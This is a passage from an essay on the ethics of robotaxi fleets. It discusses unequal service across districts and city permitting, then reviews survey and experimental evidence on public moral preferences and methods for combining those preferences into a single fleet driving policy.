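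The law is poorly suited to correcting this. After a crash, a court can ask whether one vehicle drove carelessly and whether someone was responsible. A pattern is much harder to challenge in court when every car drove lawfully and nobody intended the result. A company can also defend each decision by arguing that it reduced delay or harm overall, while no judge ever considers the total effect on a district.

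Demand forecasts can make the pattern worse. Suppose 100 people in a district want a ride, but 40 give up when they see a fifteen-minute wait. If the company forecasts demand from completed rides, it will plan for 60 people and send fewer cars. Waits will get longer and more people will give up. Hu and colleagues warn that the historical taxi records they used may contain this bias.

In their simulations, districts with unusually slow trips also clustered together. The differences between districts grew as demand rose, and where a trip began mattered more than where it ended. The researchers had no data on passengers' income or ethnicity, so they could not test whether the worse-served districts were also poorer. Ganassoli and colleagues did find that the long commutes in their model were mostly at the edges of Manhattan, which they describe as having low incomes and worse connections.

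Central control also makes such a pattern easier to correct. Human taxi drivers refuse trips and avoid neighbourhoods too, sometimes out of prejudice, and a city that wanted thousands of independent drivers to serve an outer district would have to persuade or police each of them. A fleet operator can change one rule. Coordination entrenches inequality only if nobody measures the pattern or the people who could change the rule have no reason to.

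### Values that surface after deployment

Some choices have come to public attention only after the cars were on the road. The Off the Kuff blog post *Are robotaxis actually safer than human drivers?* mentions a Waymo in Austin that stopped in the way of emergency responders after a mass shooting at a bar, and someone had to move it. One case is little evidence of how often this happens. Still, a fleet policy has to determine when a car should leave an emergency area, whether it may break a traffic rule to do so, and what happens to any passenger inside.

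O'Malley (2026), in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style ...*, defends robotaxis and thinks their safety record is remarkably good, but concedes that they have blocked traffic, which he calls a second-order problem. That is fair for most drivers stuck behind a stationary car, but a blocked street may matter more than the car's collision record to a patient waiting for an ambulance. Standard comparisons of crash rates would not include that harm.

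In 2026, Waymo temporarily suspended its service in San Antonio after one of its cars was swept onto a flooded road, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. Suspending service early in bad weather protects passengers and rescue crews but may strand people who depend on the cars to get home. A city could agree in advance on the conditions for suspension, as it does for buses and schools.

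Cities now argue about these matters mainly through permits. New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, let Waymo's testing permit expire, and Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal that would have let companies carry passengers in driverless cars outside the city. In Washington, D.C., the council seemed ready to stall a launch, but then councilmember Charles Allen introduced a bill to let robotaxis operate. The New Republic reports many such disputes at nearly every level of government.

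A yes-or-no vote on a permit is a crude way to express values. A councillor who worries about drivers' jobs, one who worries about ambulances and one who wants better service in the suburbs may all vote to delay. If the permit came with conditions on waiting times, road use and emergencies, each councillor could argue for a specific term, and the company would know what it had to change.

### Do cities have the data and the speed?

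Operators can reply that cities aren't equipped to write those terms. The company knows where its cars are, how long people wait and which manoeuvres nearly went wrong, while a council may have little more than complaints and a yearly traffic count. A public consultation takes months, while demand changes by the minute and software by the week, so a rule may be out of date before it takes effect. A company working in 15 cities might also have to meet a different definition of a fair wait in each.

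Delay also means more road deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers. The New Republic describes robotaxi enthusiasts as arguing that local resistance and worries about drivers' jobs are holding back technology that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. More than 36,000 people died on American roads in the previous year, so preventing even a small share of those deaths would be a strong argument against a slow process.

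However, that figure overstates the harm of delay in any one city. When the article appeared, fewer than 4,000 robotaxis were operating among 285 million registered vehicles in the United States, and S&P Global Mobility expected automated vehicles to make up only 0.5 per cent of the country's light-vehicle market in 2035. Waymo's cars had travelled at least 200 million miles by then, and the safety researcher Philip Koopman told the magazine that they would need to travel a billion miles before anyone knew how they affected deaths. The evidence on injuries is stronger, so a council that delays should still expect to explain why.

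The argument about speed is persuasive for dispatch but not for the terms of service. Nobody proposes that a council should decide which car collects which passenger. The models already separate the two tasks. Ganassoli and colleagues' software assigns the routes, but people have to supply the 20-minute threshold and the maximum number of cars per road. A council could set such numbers once a year and let the company choose how to meet them. Hu and colleagues' coordinator could likewise reroute cars every few moments while avoiding streets the city had closed to them.

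Cities can also act quickly when they want to. The New Republic reports that Beijing and Shanghai created pilot zones and licensing systems that helped Baidu and WeRide move rapidly to commercial service. Those governments were trying to help the industry grow, so the example doesn't show how long public deliberation would take.

The operators are right that cities have too little data, but a company may know little more about rare injuries. If 300 robotaxis a day used the residential street in the example, 5 million trips would take nearly 46 years, so no one could learn the injury rate from that street's record alone. An analyst would have to combine results from hundreds of similar streets, and only the operator has the trip records to do that. A city could require the operator to share those records as a condition of its permit.

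## Do survey answers measure values people hold

Most of the six views depend on the public's answers at some point. The Munich researchers left user studies to determine their planner's weights, and the British government held workshops to find out whether people accepted its safety standard. But a survey produces numbers even if respondents had never thought about the question. An engineer who wants to use those numbers in a fleet first needs to know whether the answers are stable.

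Two experiments seem to disagree about something basic, which is whether people will accept danger to themselves for the sake of strangers.

### Approving of a car and buying it

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of US residents between June and November 2015 for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), paying each participant 25 cents. In the main scenario, a driverless car can either kill several pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger.

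In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 participants said it was more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. Approval depended on how many pedestrians the sacrifice would save. In the second survey, 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

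The answers changed when the researchers asked about buying. In the third survey, participants who imagined riding with a family member still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for use in participants' own cars.

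Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because everyone would be safer if all cars minimised casualties, but each person is tempted to ride in one that puts its passengers first. Governments often solve such problems by regulation, but participants disliked that too. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without a rule requiring cars to sacrifice passengers to minimise casualties, and 21 with one. The researchers concluded that the rule might increase deaths overall by delaying the adoption of safer cars. They also warned that the issue was very new and that public opinion might change.

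A person can think a rule is right and still not want to take on the risk it brings, so the two sets of answers are compatible, and the surveys may have measured both a moral judgement and a private interest accurately. The buying answers are also less useful to a robotaxi company than to a carmaker, because someone who hails a car for fifteen minutes may care less about its crash policy than someone choosing a car for the family.

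### A small risk instead of a certain death

Krügel and Uhl ran their German experiment in December 2021. Each participant saw one of 29 traffic situations, with red bars showing the chance of a collision on each side, and put the self-driving car where they thought it should drive. With one person in each neighbouring car, participants put it almost exactly in the middle. The researchers estimated that raising the number in one neighbouring car from one to five moved the self-driving car about nine steps, out of 99, away from that car. When participants imagined themselves riding in the self-driving car, the shift was about six and a half steps, but the difference between the two shifts was within the margin of error.

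The riders had therefore accepted a slightly higher chance of dying to protect a fuller car. Krügel and Uhl compare this to entering a burning building to save a child, which a person may do if there is a chance of getting out alive, but not if death is certain.

Another explanation is that a small move from the middle position adds very little to the rider's own risk, because that risk is at its minimum there. Suppose the chance of hitting each neighbouring car doubles with every 20 steps towards it. The figures below are invented and refer to 10 million such moments, with five people in the fuller car and one in the other.

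| Position of the car | Hits the fuller car | Hits the other car | Rider killed | Others killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Two steps from the middle | 9.3 | 10.7 | 20.05 | 57.4 |
| Nine steps from the middle | 7.3 | 13.7 | 21 | 50.3 |

Moving two steps saves about 55 strangers for each additional rider who dies, while moving nine steps saves only about ten per additional rider death. Someone who valued her own life 30 times as highly as a stranger's would move nearly two steps but would refuse to die for ten pedestrians. The same person could therefore act altruistically in the German experiment and choose to protect herself in the American surveys without any change in her values.

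The number of strangers traded for each passenger can't explain everything, because at nine steps it is ten, the same as in the American scenario. Someone who judged the trades only by multiplying deaths by probabilities would have to accept both or reject both.

The experiments also asked different questions. Krügel and Uhl asked where the car *should* drive, but not whether participants would buy or ride in it. Bonnefon and colleagues' American participants also gave altruistic answers about what a car should do, even when they imagined themselves inside. Their selfish answers were about buying such a car, so Krügel and Uhl's German experiment can't show that this self-interest goes away when risks are small.

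Two other studies suggest that the form of the question matters. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked people to program their own car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but perceived risk of injury influenced the choice. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) put people in driving dilemmas and found them surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves. Neither result fits the idea that people always put themselves first when death is possible.

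Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, report a larger experiment with almost 11,000 people in eight countries. In every country, the vast majority weighed how severe a collision would be as well as how likely it was, and the countries hardly differed. The researchers say the social dilemma disappears in everyday traffic. This agreement makes it unlikely that the German result was a fluke, and it contrasts with the Moral Machine, where answers differed between countries. But participants in other countries may also have been generous because they had to give up so little.

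### What happened to the other 2,297 people

According to Krügel and Uhl's 2022 preprint, control questions removed 56 per cent of the people who began the German experiment. By comparison, Bonnefon and colleagues typically lost about 10 per cent of each sample to an attention check. The main text of the journal article on the German experiment mentions only the 1,807 participants who remained and calls them representative, because the survey company matched them to the population by age, gender and federal state.

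The exclusions don't bias the comparison between riders and onlookers. Participants answered the control questions before they saw their traffic situation, which was randomly assigned, so the two groups were alike among people who understood the task.

The claim about Germans in general is weaker, because people who read instructions carefully may differ from others of the same age and gender. The preprint contains some evidence of this. Participants also tried a well-known puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball, in which the obvious answer is wrong. The quarter who solved it gave the fuller car about three more steps of room when the self-driving car was empty, but not when they imagined riding in it. If the control questions also selected people who think carefully, the experiment may overstate how much the public cares about how many people are at risk.

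If the people who were turned away would have put the car in the middle on average, including them would cut the nine-step shift to about four. The shift would still be in the same direction, but an engineer who used the original answers to set a weight would be wrong by more than half.

Krügel and Uhl invited some participants back to check that they had understood the picture. In one group, 51 people placed the car where they thought their own risk was lowest, and their average position was the exact middle. In another, 50 of 57 picked the correct picture. These people had already passed the control questions, so the results don't show whether those who failed understood the picture.

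The journal version adds a comparison that counts the rider among the victims. A crash that kills the rider and two people in another car then counts as three deaths, the same as a crash that kills three people in the other car. Krügel and Uhl again found no significant difference between riders and onlookers. But with about 300 people in each group, neither group's response to the number of deaths was statistically significant, so this test adds little. In the main comparison, the riders' response was a quarter weaker than the onlookers'. An experiment with the same design would need about 17,000 people to reliably detect a real difference of that size.

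The two versions also differ on cyclists. In the preprint, participants gave a cyclist significantly more room than a car with one passenger when the car on the other side held four or five people. The journal article reports only a possible small bonus for cyclists. In the eight-country study, participants gave cyclists no more protection than their greater vulnerability justified.

### Letting people choose equality

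Bigman and Gray tested their claim that the Moral Machine made people appear to want inequality by forcing them to choose whom to save. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one feature, such as gender, at a time. When the feature was gender, one group had to choose between killing men to save women and killing women to save men, and 87.7 per cent chose to save women. The other group could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9 per cent did so.

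Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, replied in the same issue of *Nature*. Their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* objects that the word "kill" appears in the first two options but not in the third. One could equally well describe the third option as killing men and women indiscriminately, which would sound much worse.

Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording with 843 Americans, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering a given feature. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and social status (84.7). But Awad and colleagues point out that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. On lawfulness, 53.1 per cent now preferred to save people who obeyed the law.

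Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the original website. After answering the dilemmas, 585,531 visitors chose to set a slider for each feature, where the midpoint meant equal treatment. They clearly favoured humans over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally over people crossing illegally. The midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and staying in the lane versus swerving. They also chose equal treatment for social status, although their answers to the dilemmas had favoured people of high status.

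Each slider started near the position implied by the visitor's own earlier choices, which may have influenced where the visitor left it. The result for status is especially convincing because visitors moved away from their starting point. The preference for the young is less certain. It was strong in the dilemmas and on the sliders, but about 80 per cent of participants in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.

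"Treat people equally" is also too vague for a planner. It could mean counting everyone's risk the same in the total or making everyone bear the same risk. In the Munich planner, the terms for these two aims favoured different gaps to the cyclist. So even if nearly everyone agrees that men and women should be treated equally, they may disagree about how much room to give a cyclist.

### Text, screens and headsets

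Reading about a dilemma is very different from facing one on a street, so some researchers have put people in virtual streets. *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 85 people, mostly from a local university, chose between potential victims. Every participant saw the dilemmas both as text and as a three-dimensional scene from the driver's seat. Half wore a virtual-reality headset and had about four seconds to decide, and half used an ordinary screen without a time limit. In a second experiment, 93 people wore headsets and sometimes had less than two seconds to decide.

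The choices were much the same in every format. Participants saved children in about 90 per cent of the cases involving them and elderly people in about 10 per cent. The main exception was that participants saved elderly people more often in the realistic scenes in the second experiment. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that the written word "elderly" reduces a person to their age, or that the figures on the screen looked younger. Participants paid less attention to age when they had less than two seconds to decide, perhaps because they couldn't always recognise who was in front of them.

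These results suggest that showing dilemmas in pictures or through a headset makes little difference to people's answers, but every version forced participants to choose between two victims. Bigman and Gray changed the available answers rather than the medium and found a much larger effect.

Virtual reality greatly changes people's choices in some classic dilemmas. In one, a person can stop a trolley from killing a group by pushing a man into its path. In *Virtual Morality* (2016), Francis, Howard and colleagues found that 10 per cent of people who read about the case would push him, while 63.3 per cent of those in a virtual version did. The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* describes a smaller gap in the ordinary trolley case. Among 40 people who tried both versions, 76 per cent of choices in text and 95 per cent in virtual reality saved the larger number.

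Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that the results differ because classic dilemmas involve a conflict between a rule against killing and the aim of saving more people, whereas in most traffic dilemmas people compare victims. If they are right, headsets make the most difference to answers about whether a car may steer into someone who was not in danger, and the rule of braking in lane depends on that question.

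A more realistic scenario doesn't necessarily produce better answers. In *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality*, some participants in the virtual reality scenario said they had acted by mistake or on impulse, while nobody who answered on paper gave this reason. Engineers have time to think, so they don't need to copy choices made on impulse.

### Asking the same person again

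If survey answers express values people hold, people should mostly give the same answer when they see the same question again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, using a moral choice unrelated to vehicles: which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order.

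In the larger of two studies, which analysed answers from 52 people, participants almost always repeated their answers to easy questions. On three hard questions that divided the group, they gave their own less common answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that a person asked one of these hard questions twice would give different answers nearly one time in five. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six questions.

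Participants took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. They were also less consistent when their other answers suggested that they valued the two patients almost equally, so many of the changes seem to have occurred where participants had only a slight preference.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Models of the same person from sessions on different days agreed on 80 to 83 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the 73 to 78 per cent for models of different people. For an imaginary participant who always followed the same rule, the figure was 89 per cent, so part of the disagreement between models of the same person came from the modelling.

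These results come from kidney patients and small samples, and many participants dropped out. But the same paper cites Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), who found that 8 to 20 per cent of people reversed their judgement on dilemmas closer to the trolley problem. Some of the choices that the Dutch students' formula failed to predict may likewise come from people who would have answered differently on another day.

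Wavering distorts the results of a large survey less than those of a small one. Suppose 60 people in 100 prefer option A, and each person gives the opposite answer 14 per cent of the time. About 57 will then choose A, so the survey still finds a majority for A but understates its size. A reward model trained on two raters, like the one at Stony Brook, has too few people for their reversals to balance out in this way.

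However, a large sample can't correct an error that everyone shares. If the word "kill" makes people less likely to choose an option, surveying a million of them makes the result more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

### What people say and how they drive

Stated values may also differ from behaviour. Krügel and Uhl argue that drivers' interests in the moment always override the principles they would endorse when calm, and that automated vehicles could hold everyone to those principles. They offer no driving data to support this. The students who preferred a car to drive more defensively than they do fit the argument, but they were judging the ride as passengers, not how the driving affected other people.

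In 2020, Awad and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet record real consumer choices between driverless cars. Robotaxis have partly changed that. Passengers can compare fares and waiting times but can't see how much room a company's cars leave cyclists, so their choice of company is weak evidence of their moral preferences.

When people's survey answers conflict with how they drive, either can be misleading evidence of their values. A driver who is late for work may squeeze past a cyclist and regret it. But a respondent gives up nothing by saying they would wait, and may want to look good. Sütfeld and colleagues measured participants' general tendency to give socially approved answers and found that it had at most small effects on their choices. Krügel and Uhl propose a more direct test, in which participants would lose real money whenever "their" car had a collision.

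### Which findings survive a change of method

Some preferences appear however researchers ask about them, while others depend on the format.

| Finding | Supporting evidence | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Save more people rather than fewer | Forced choices, sliders, the option of equality, small risks | None of the methods reversed it |
| Ignore social status | Sliders, the option of equality | Forced choices |
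| Save the young first | Forced choices in text and virtual reality, sliders | The option of equality |
| Give cyclists more room than their vulnerability requires | A weak effect in Germany | The eight-country study |
| Refuse a car that may sacrifice its passengers | Questions about buying | Questions about how a car should act |

The preference for saving more people is the safest basis for a fleet's policy. It held even in Bigman and Gray's first study, where equal treatment was the most common answer for the other seven features. The evidence against using social status is also good, since visitors rejected their own earlier choices when they saw those choices presented as a policy. The other three findings are not reliable enough to justify giving them weight in a fleet's decisions.

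Even when people prefer saving more people, their answers don't reliably show how strong that preference is. The German participants knew only that the risk was very small, so their answers don't show how many additional collisions they would accept to prevent one severe crash, which is the ratio a cost function requires.

A study could settle the main dispute by giving the same people several versions of one choice. Participants would decide how a robotaxi should divide risk between its passenger and the people around it, then say whether they would ride in a car with that policy. In one version, the passenger's death would be certain. In another, it would be a stated small risk, with the same number of strangers saved for each passenger lost. A third would describe the expected injuries across a city in a year. If people refused to ride only when death was certain, Krügel and Uhl would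 be right that everyday risk removes the social dilemma. If they also refused when the risk was small, the dilemma would have seemed to disappear only because the researchers had stopped asking about it.

The researchers would repeat the questions a month later. They would give people who failed the comprehension checks a clearer explanation and a second try, then publish the results with and without them. Some participants would risk losing money in a simulated collision. Others would let the researchers record how much room they left cyclists during a month of ordinary driving and compare it with their answers.

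## Whose values count, and how they can be combined

Stable survey answers can still conflict. Cyclists may want more room than passengers are willing to wait for, and both groups may give the same answers a month later. A fleet has one policy, so someone has to decide whose answers to collect and how to combine them into a single choice.

### A vote held before the crash

A car with failed brakes has no time to poll the public. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed predicting the vote instead. They used 18,254,285 comparisons that 1,303,778 people had made on the Moral Machine website. Their system has four steps:

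- Collection. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. A list of 23 features describes each outcome: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of the site's 20 characters, and how many there are in total.
- Learning. A statistical model estimates a weight for each feature, separately for every voter.
- Summary. The system averages the voters' weights into a single set.
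- Choice. In a new case, the car scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the highest score. It does so only if every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter.

The model of a single voter is:

*P*(A preferred to B) = Φ(*β* · (A − B))

Here *β* is the voter's list of weights. The model multiplies each weight by the difference between the two outcomes on that feature and adds up the results. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50 per cent and a total of 1 gives 84 per cent.

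The researchers tested the summary step on 3,000 cases. They compared the choice made using the average weights to the winner of a vote among the individual models, under a rule that awards points by rank. The two agreed in 98.2 per cent of cases with two outcomes and 95.1 per cent of cases with ten. Averaging therefore rarely changed the choice, but the test can't show that the system chooses as real people would, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million voters would have answered the test cases.

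The models of individual voters are less reliable because each voter made only about 14 comparisons, too few to determine 23 weights. In a simulation with 20 features, even 30 comparisons per voter led to the right winner only 74.6 per cent of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this error to cancel out across voters, and they cite later work that improved the predictions by assuming that voters resemble one another. They concede that the choice of features, which include gender and profession, is contentious.

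They also prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in their system. Any rule will accept the outcome with the highest average score as a winner if the rule treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never makes an outcome lose because it gained support. But the proof applies to the summary model, which represents society as one set of weights with random variation around it. If society consists of groups with different weights, reasonable voting rules can disagree, and a majority vote may not produce a winner.

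### A majority that goes round in circles

Suppose 100 people have to decide what a fleet's cars should do when they come up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. A car can squeeze past within its lane, cross the centre line to pass wide, or stay behind. Passengers want to avoid delay, cyclists hate close passes, and oncoming drivers don't want a car on their side of the road. The table shows how each group ranks the three options, with 1 as the best.

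| Group | Squeeze past | Pass wide | Stay behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 passengers | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 33 cyclists | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 32 oncoming drivers | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In pairwise votes, squeezing past beats passing wide by 67 to 33, passing wide beats staying behind by 68 to 32, and staying behind beats squeezing past by 65 to 35. Whichever manoeuvre the fleet uses, about two-thirds of the voters would prefer one of the others. If an official holds a vote between two of the manoeuvres and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so the official decides the result by choosing the order.

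Averaging the groups' weights avoids the cycle. Suppose each manoeuvre has one fault (closeness, crossing the line or delay) and the numbers in the table are also the penalty points each group gives that fault. The average penalties are 1.98 for squeezing past, 1.99 for passing wide and 2.03 for staying behind, so the car squeezes past.

Suppose the oncoming drivers multiply all their penalties by ten. Their ranking doesn't change, but the averages become 7.74, 10.63 and 4.91, and the car stays behind. The smallest group gets its first choice by stating more extreme numbers, and either of the other groups could do the same. Since the original averages were nearly equal, a single oncoming driver multiplying by ten would be enough.

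A limit on the numbers helps only partly. If everyone has six points to distribute, the oncoming drivers can put three on closeness, three on crossing the line and none on delay. The averages are then 2.30, 1.99 and 1.71, and the car again stays behind. The median is harder to manipulate, but with the original numbers it gives every manoeuvre a penalty of 2, leaving them tied.

Averaging can go wrong in this way even when every voter answers honestly. With only 14 answers, many sets of weights will usually match all of a voter's choices, and doubling the weights in any such set makes the fit look even better. Unless the software limits the size of the weights, large ones may reflect the fitting method rather than strong feelings.

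Averaging can protect minorities because it counts how strongly people care, which a majority vote ignores. A majority vote lets 51 people save a second each by putting the other 49 in serious danger. An average can protect the 49 if people report their preferences honestly. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) cites earlier research on both strategic voting and how averaging protects minorities.

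### Letting the passenger choose

One way to avoid combining everyone's values is to let each passenger choose the car's ethical setting. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a dial with three positions. The altruistic setting puts other people first, the egoistic setting puts passengers first, and the impartial setting counts everyone equally. If the passengers are in no danger, the dial has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

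The three legal scholars also describe a continuous version. The passenger's life has weight *x* and another person's life has weight 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each weight by that person's probability of death and chooses the action with the lower score. Suppose *x* is 0.6. If swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger, it scores 0.30. If going straight has a 90 per cent chance of killing the other person, it scores 0.36, so the car swerves. If the other person's risk were 70 per cent, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would go straight, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

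Their argument for the dial is partly legal. A driver who saves himself at a pedestrian's expense may be able to plead necessity, a defence for people facing serious danger that they didn't cause. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance is in no danger, and many legal systems may not excuse him. Contissa and colleagues think the defence could cover a passenger who chose the setting, because their own life is at stake. The dial might also make people more willing to use the cars, and it lets them change the setting when they have a child on board.

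The pedestrian has no say in how the dial is set. At *x* = 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10 per cent risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be lawful and want each legal system to limit how selfish the setting can be. They also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings. But once the law limits the dial, the public is again deciding how much a stranger's life must count, and the passenger chooses only within that range. In a robotaxi, most passengers would probably leave the dial where the operator had set it.

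### One setting for everyone

Gogoll and Müller (2017) argue that even selfish people should want a mandatory ethics setting, because passengers who could choose their own would face a prisoner's dilemma. Bonnefon and colleagues called this kind of problem a social dilemma.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a selfish setting lowers a passenger's yearly risk of death by 1 in a million but adds a total of 3 in a million to other people's risks. Each passenger gains by choosing it, whatever the others do. If everyone in a city rides and chooses it, each person's risk falls by 1 in a million because of their own choice but rises by an average of 3 in a million because of other people's, a net increase of 2 in a million. If only a few people never ride and all the riders choose the selfish setting, the risk to each non-rider rises by about 3 in a million, with no reduction to offset it.

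Gogoll and Müller argue that even people who would have chosen an altruistic setting would eventually give it up, because selfish passengers would take advantage of them. They want the government to impose an industry standard with the maxim "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings. He argues that a personal setting that protects the passenger regardless of the harm to others uses those people merely as a means. A mandatory setting takes a life-and-death decision away from the individual and sacrifices some people as a means of saving others. He adds the utilitarian objection that people might come to fear a system that could sacrifice any of them at any moment. He would therefore give cars no rules for choosing one life over another.

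That would keep a car from selecting victims by rule, but the car wouldn't be neutral, because it would still use its ordinary cost function to choose a path in an emergency. The statistical trolley problem would also remain, and a fleet needs some common policy to address it. The dispute over mandatory settings is about whether that policy may count lives in a crash.

The evidence on who the public thinks should decide is thin. In an online poll by the Open Roboethics initiative about a car that must hit either a child or a tunnel wall, 44 per cent of respondents wanted the passenger to decide, 33 per cent lawmakers and 12 per cent the designer or manufacturer. The respondents were readers who chose to answer, and the question was about a stark dilemma rather than everyday traffic.

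### Drawing lots

Some writers would leave close cases to chance. If two people face the same danger and the car can save only one, a lottery gives each a 50% chance of being saved, whereas a fixed rule, such as always steering left, gives one of them no chance. A lottery also prevents prejudice about the victims from affecting the choice.

*Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (Rafiee, 2025) reports a survey of Australian adults that offered random choice as an answer. Participants considered six crashes and read about the legal position in each. The random option was the most popular answer in five. In the sixth, the car could kill its passenger, kill a motorcyclist without a helmet or severely injure a motorcyclist in full protective gear, and most participants chose the injury.

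The article gives neither the number of participants nor any percentages, so the random option's lead could be large or tiny. Rafiee's own policy also makes little use of random choice. His rules favour injury over death, direct harm towards those who caused the danger, and avoid actively killing anyone. The car draws lots only when these rules can't settle the case, and they settle all six crashes. In the last, the car kills its three passengers rather than hit one pedestrian who is crossing legally. Participants who voted for a lottery might not expect their votes to be used to support this policy.

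The strongest objection to lotteries is that they disregard potentially good reasons for choosing one option, such as a small but real difference in the number of people at risk. Someone has to set the size below which a difference is disregarded. A reasonable limit would be the margin of error in the car's own estimates, because a smaller difference doesn't reliably show which option is better.

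Lotteries are less suitable for ordinary driving, where the car can divide the risk by choosing an intermediate distance. Suppose the risk to a cyclist is 4 in 10 million when a car passes at 1 metre, 2 in 10 million at 1.25 metres, and 1 in 10 million at 1.5 metres. A car that chooses between 1 and 1.5 metres with equal probability imposes an average risk of 2.5 in 10 million. Always passing at 1.25 metres lowers the risk to 2 in 10 million and lets the cyclist know what to expect.

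### A setting for each country

Countries differ in their traffic laws and habits, and the Moral Machine found clusters of countries with different preferences. A government also has a better claim to represent its residents than a company or a worldwide average. Germany led the world in regulating self-driving cars with its 2021 act, according to Kirchmair (2023) in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*.

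Separate settings for each country still overrule many people. Suppose 60 per cent of people in one country and 40 per cent in another, equally large, want cars to stay behind cyclists. A common policy satisfies half of the combined population, while separate policies satisfy 60 per cent and leave 40 per cent outvoted in their own country. The gain from separate policies would be even smaller for everyday risk, on which Krügel and Uhl found little difference between eight countries. A national majority can also be unjust, and a preference for sparing executives over homeless people wouldn't become acceptable just because it was popular locally.

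### When designers doubt their own principles

A company might also admit that it doesn't know which moral theory is right. LessWrong's *Moral Uncertainty* describes two ways to act on such doubt. A person can follow the most probable theory, or choose the action with the highest expected moral value, weighting each theory's judgement by the probability that it is correct. Bhargava and Kim (2017) recommend the second approach for automated vehicles.

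Suppose an engineer gives a 60 per cent probability to the theory that a car should minimise total harm, and 40 per cent to the theory that it must never steer into someone who was not in danger. In a certain emergency, swerving is 1 point better than braking under the first theory and 10 points worse under the second. A car that follows the more probable theory swerves, but one that maximises expected value brakes, because the expected value of swerving relative to braking is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. Braking seems sensible, because the car gives up a small benefit to avoid what may be a grave wrong.

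Utilitarianism and a theory of rights have no common unit, so it is difficult to say how many points each should assign. If the engineer multiplies the first theory's score by ten, the expected value becomes +2 and the car swerves, yet neither the old score nor the new one is obviously wrong. A theory that she thinks has only a 1 per cent chance of being true could determine the choice in every case if its scores were large enough, just as the oncoming drivers got the outcome they wanted with larger penalties.

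In *Computer Says I Don't Know*, Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) base a model of moral uncertainty on people's choices rather than on the engineer's own doubts. They use a latent class model, which sorts people into groups with similar preferences, and apply it to an imaginary AI that makes transport policy. This provides evidence about what the public thinks, but the share of people who hold a view isn't the probability that the view is true.

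### From "most people prefer" to "the car should"

The Moral Machine was at first meant to describe what people prefer. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that three of the Moral Machine's creators then helped propose using the same data to automate decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues defend this step by arguing that philosophers have debated principles for centuries without agreeing, while cars still need a way to make decisions.

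Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, reply that combining people's opinions doesn't avoid moral questions. Designers still have to make moral decisions about who takes part, how to measure opinions and which rule to combine them with. In the narrow-road example, the same 100 opinions could support any of the three manoeuvres, depending on the rule.

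Bracanović makes the more basic objection that a vote on ethics settings doesn't establish which settings are right, just as a referendum on capital punishment doesn't establish whether capital punishment is right. This is correct, but people who disagree about a speed limit can still accept the result of a vote because they had a fair say and can try to change it later. A fair procedure gives an operator a reason to follow one acceptable policy rather than another, though it can't make an unacceptable policy acceptable.

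Consent justifies a policy more strongly than majority support does, because it comes from the people who bear the risk. Bracanović notes that a customer can presume a delivery driver's consent to bring a pizza, but not his consent to be run over so that the customer's car avoids a truck. Unlike robotaxi passengers, pedestrians can't opt out, so defenders of a policy have to argue that pedestrians would consent if asked.

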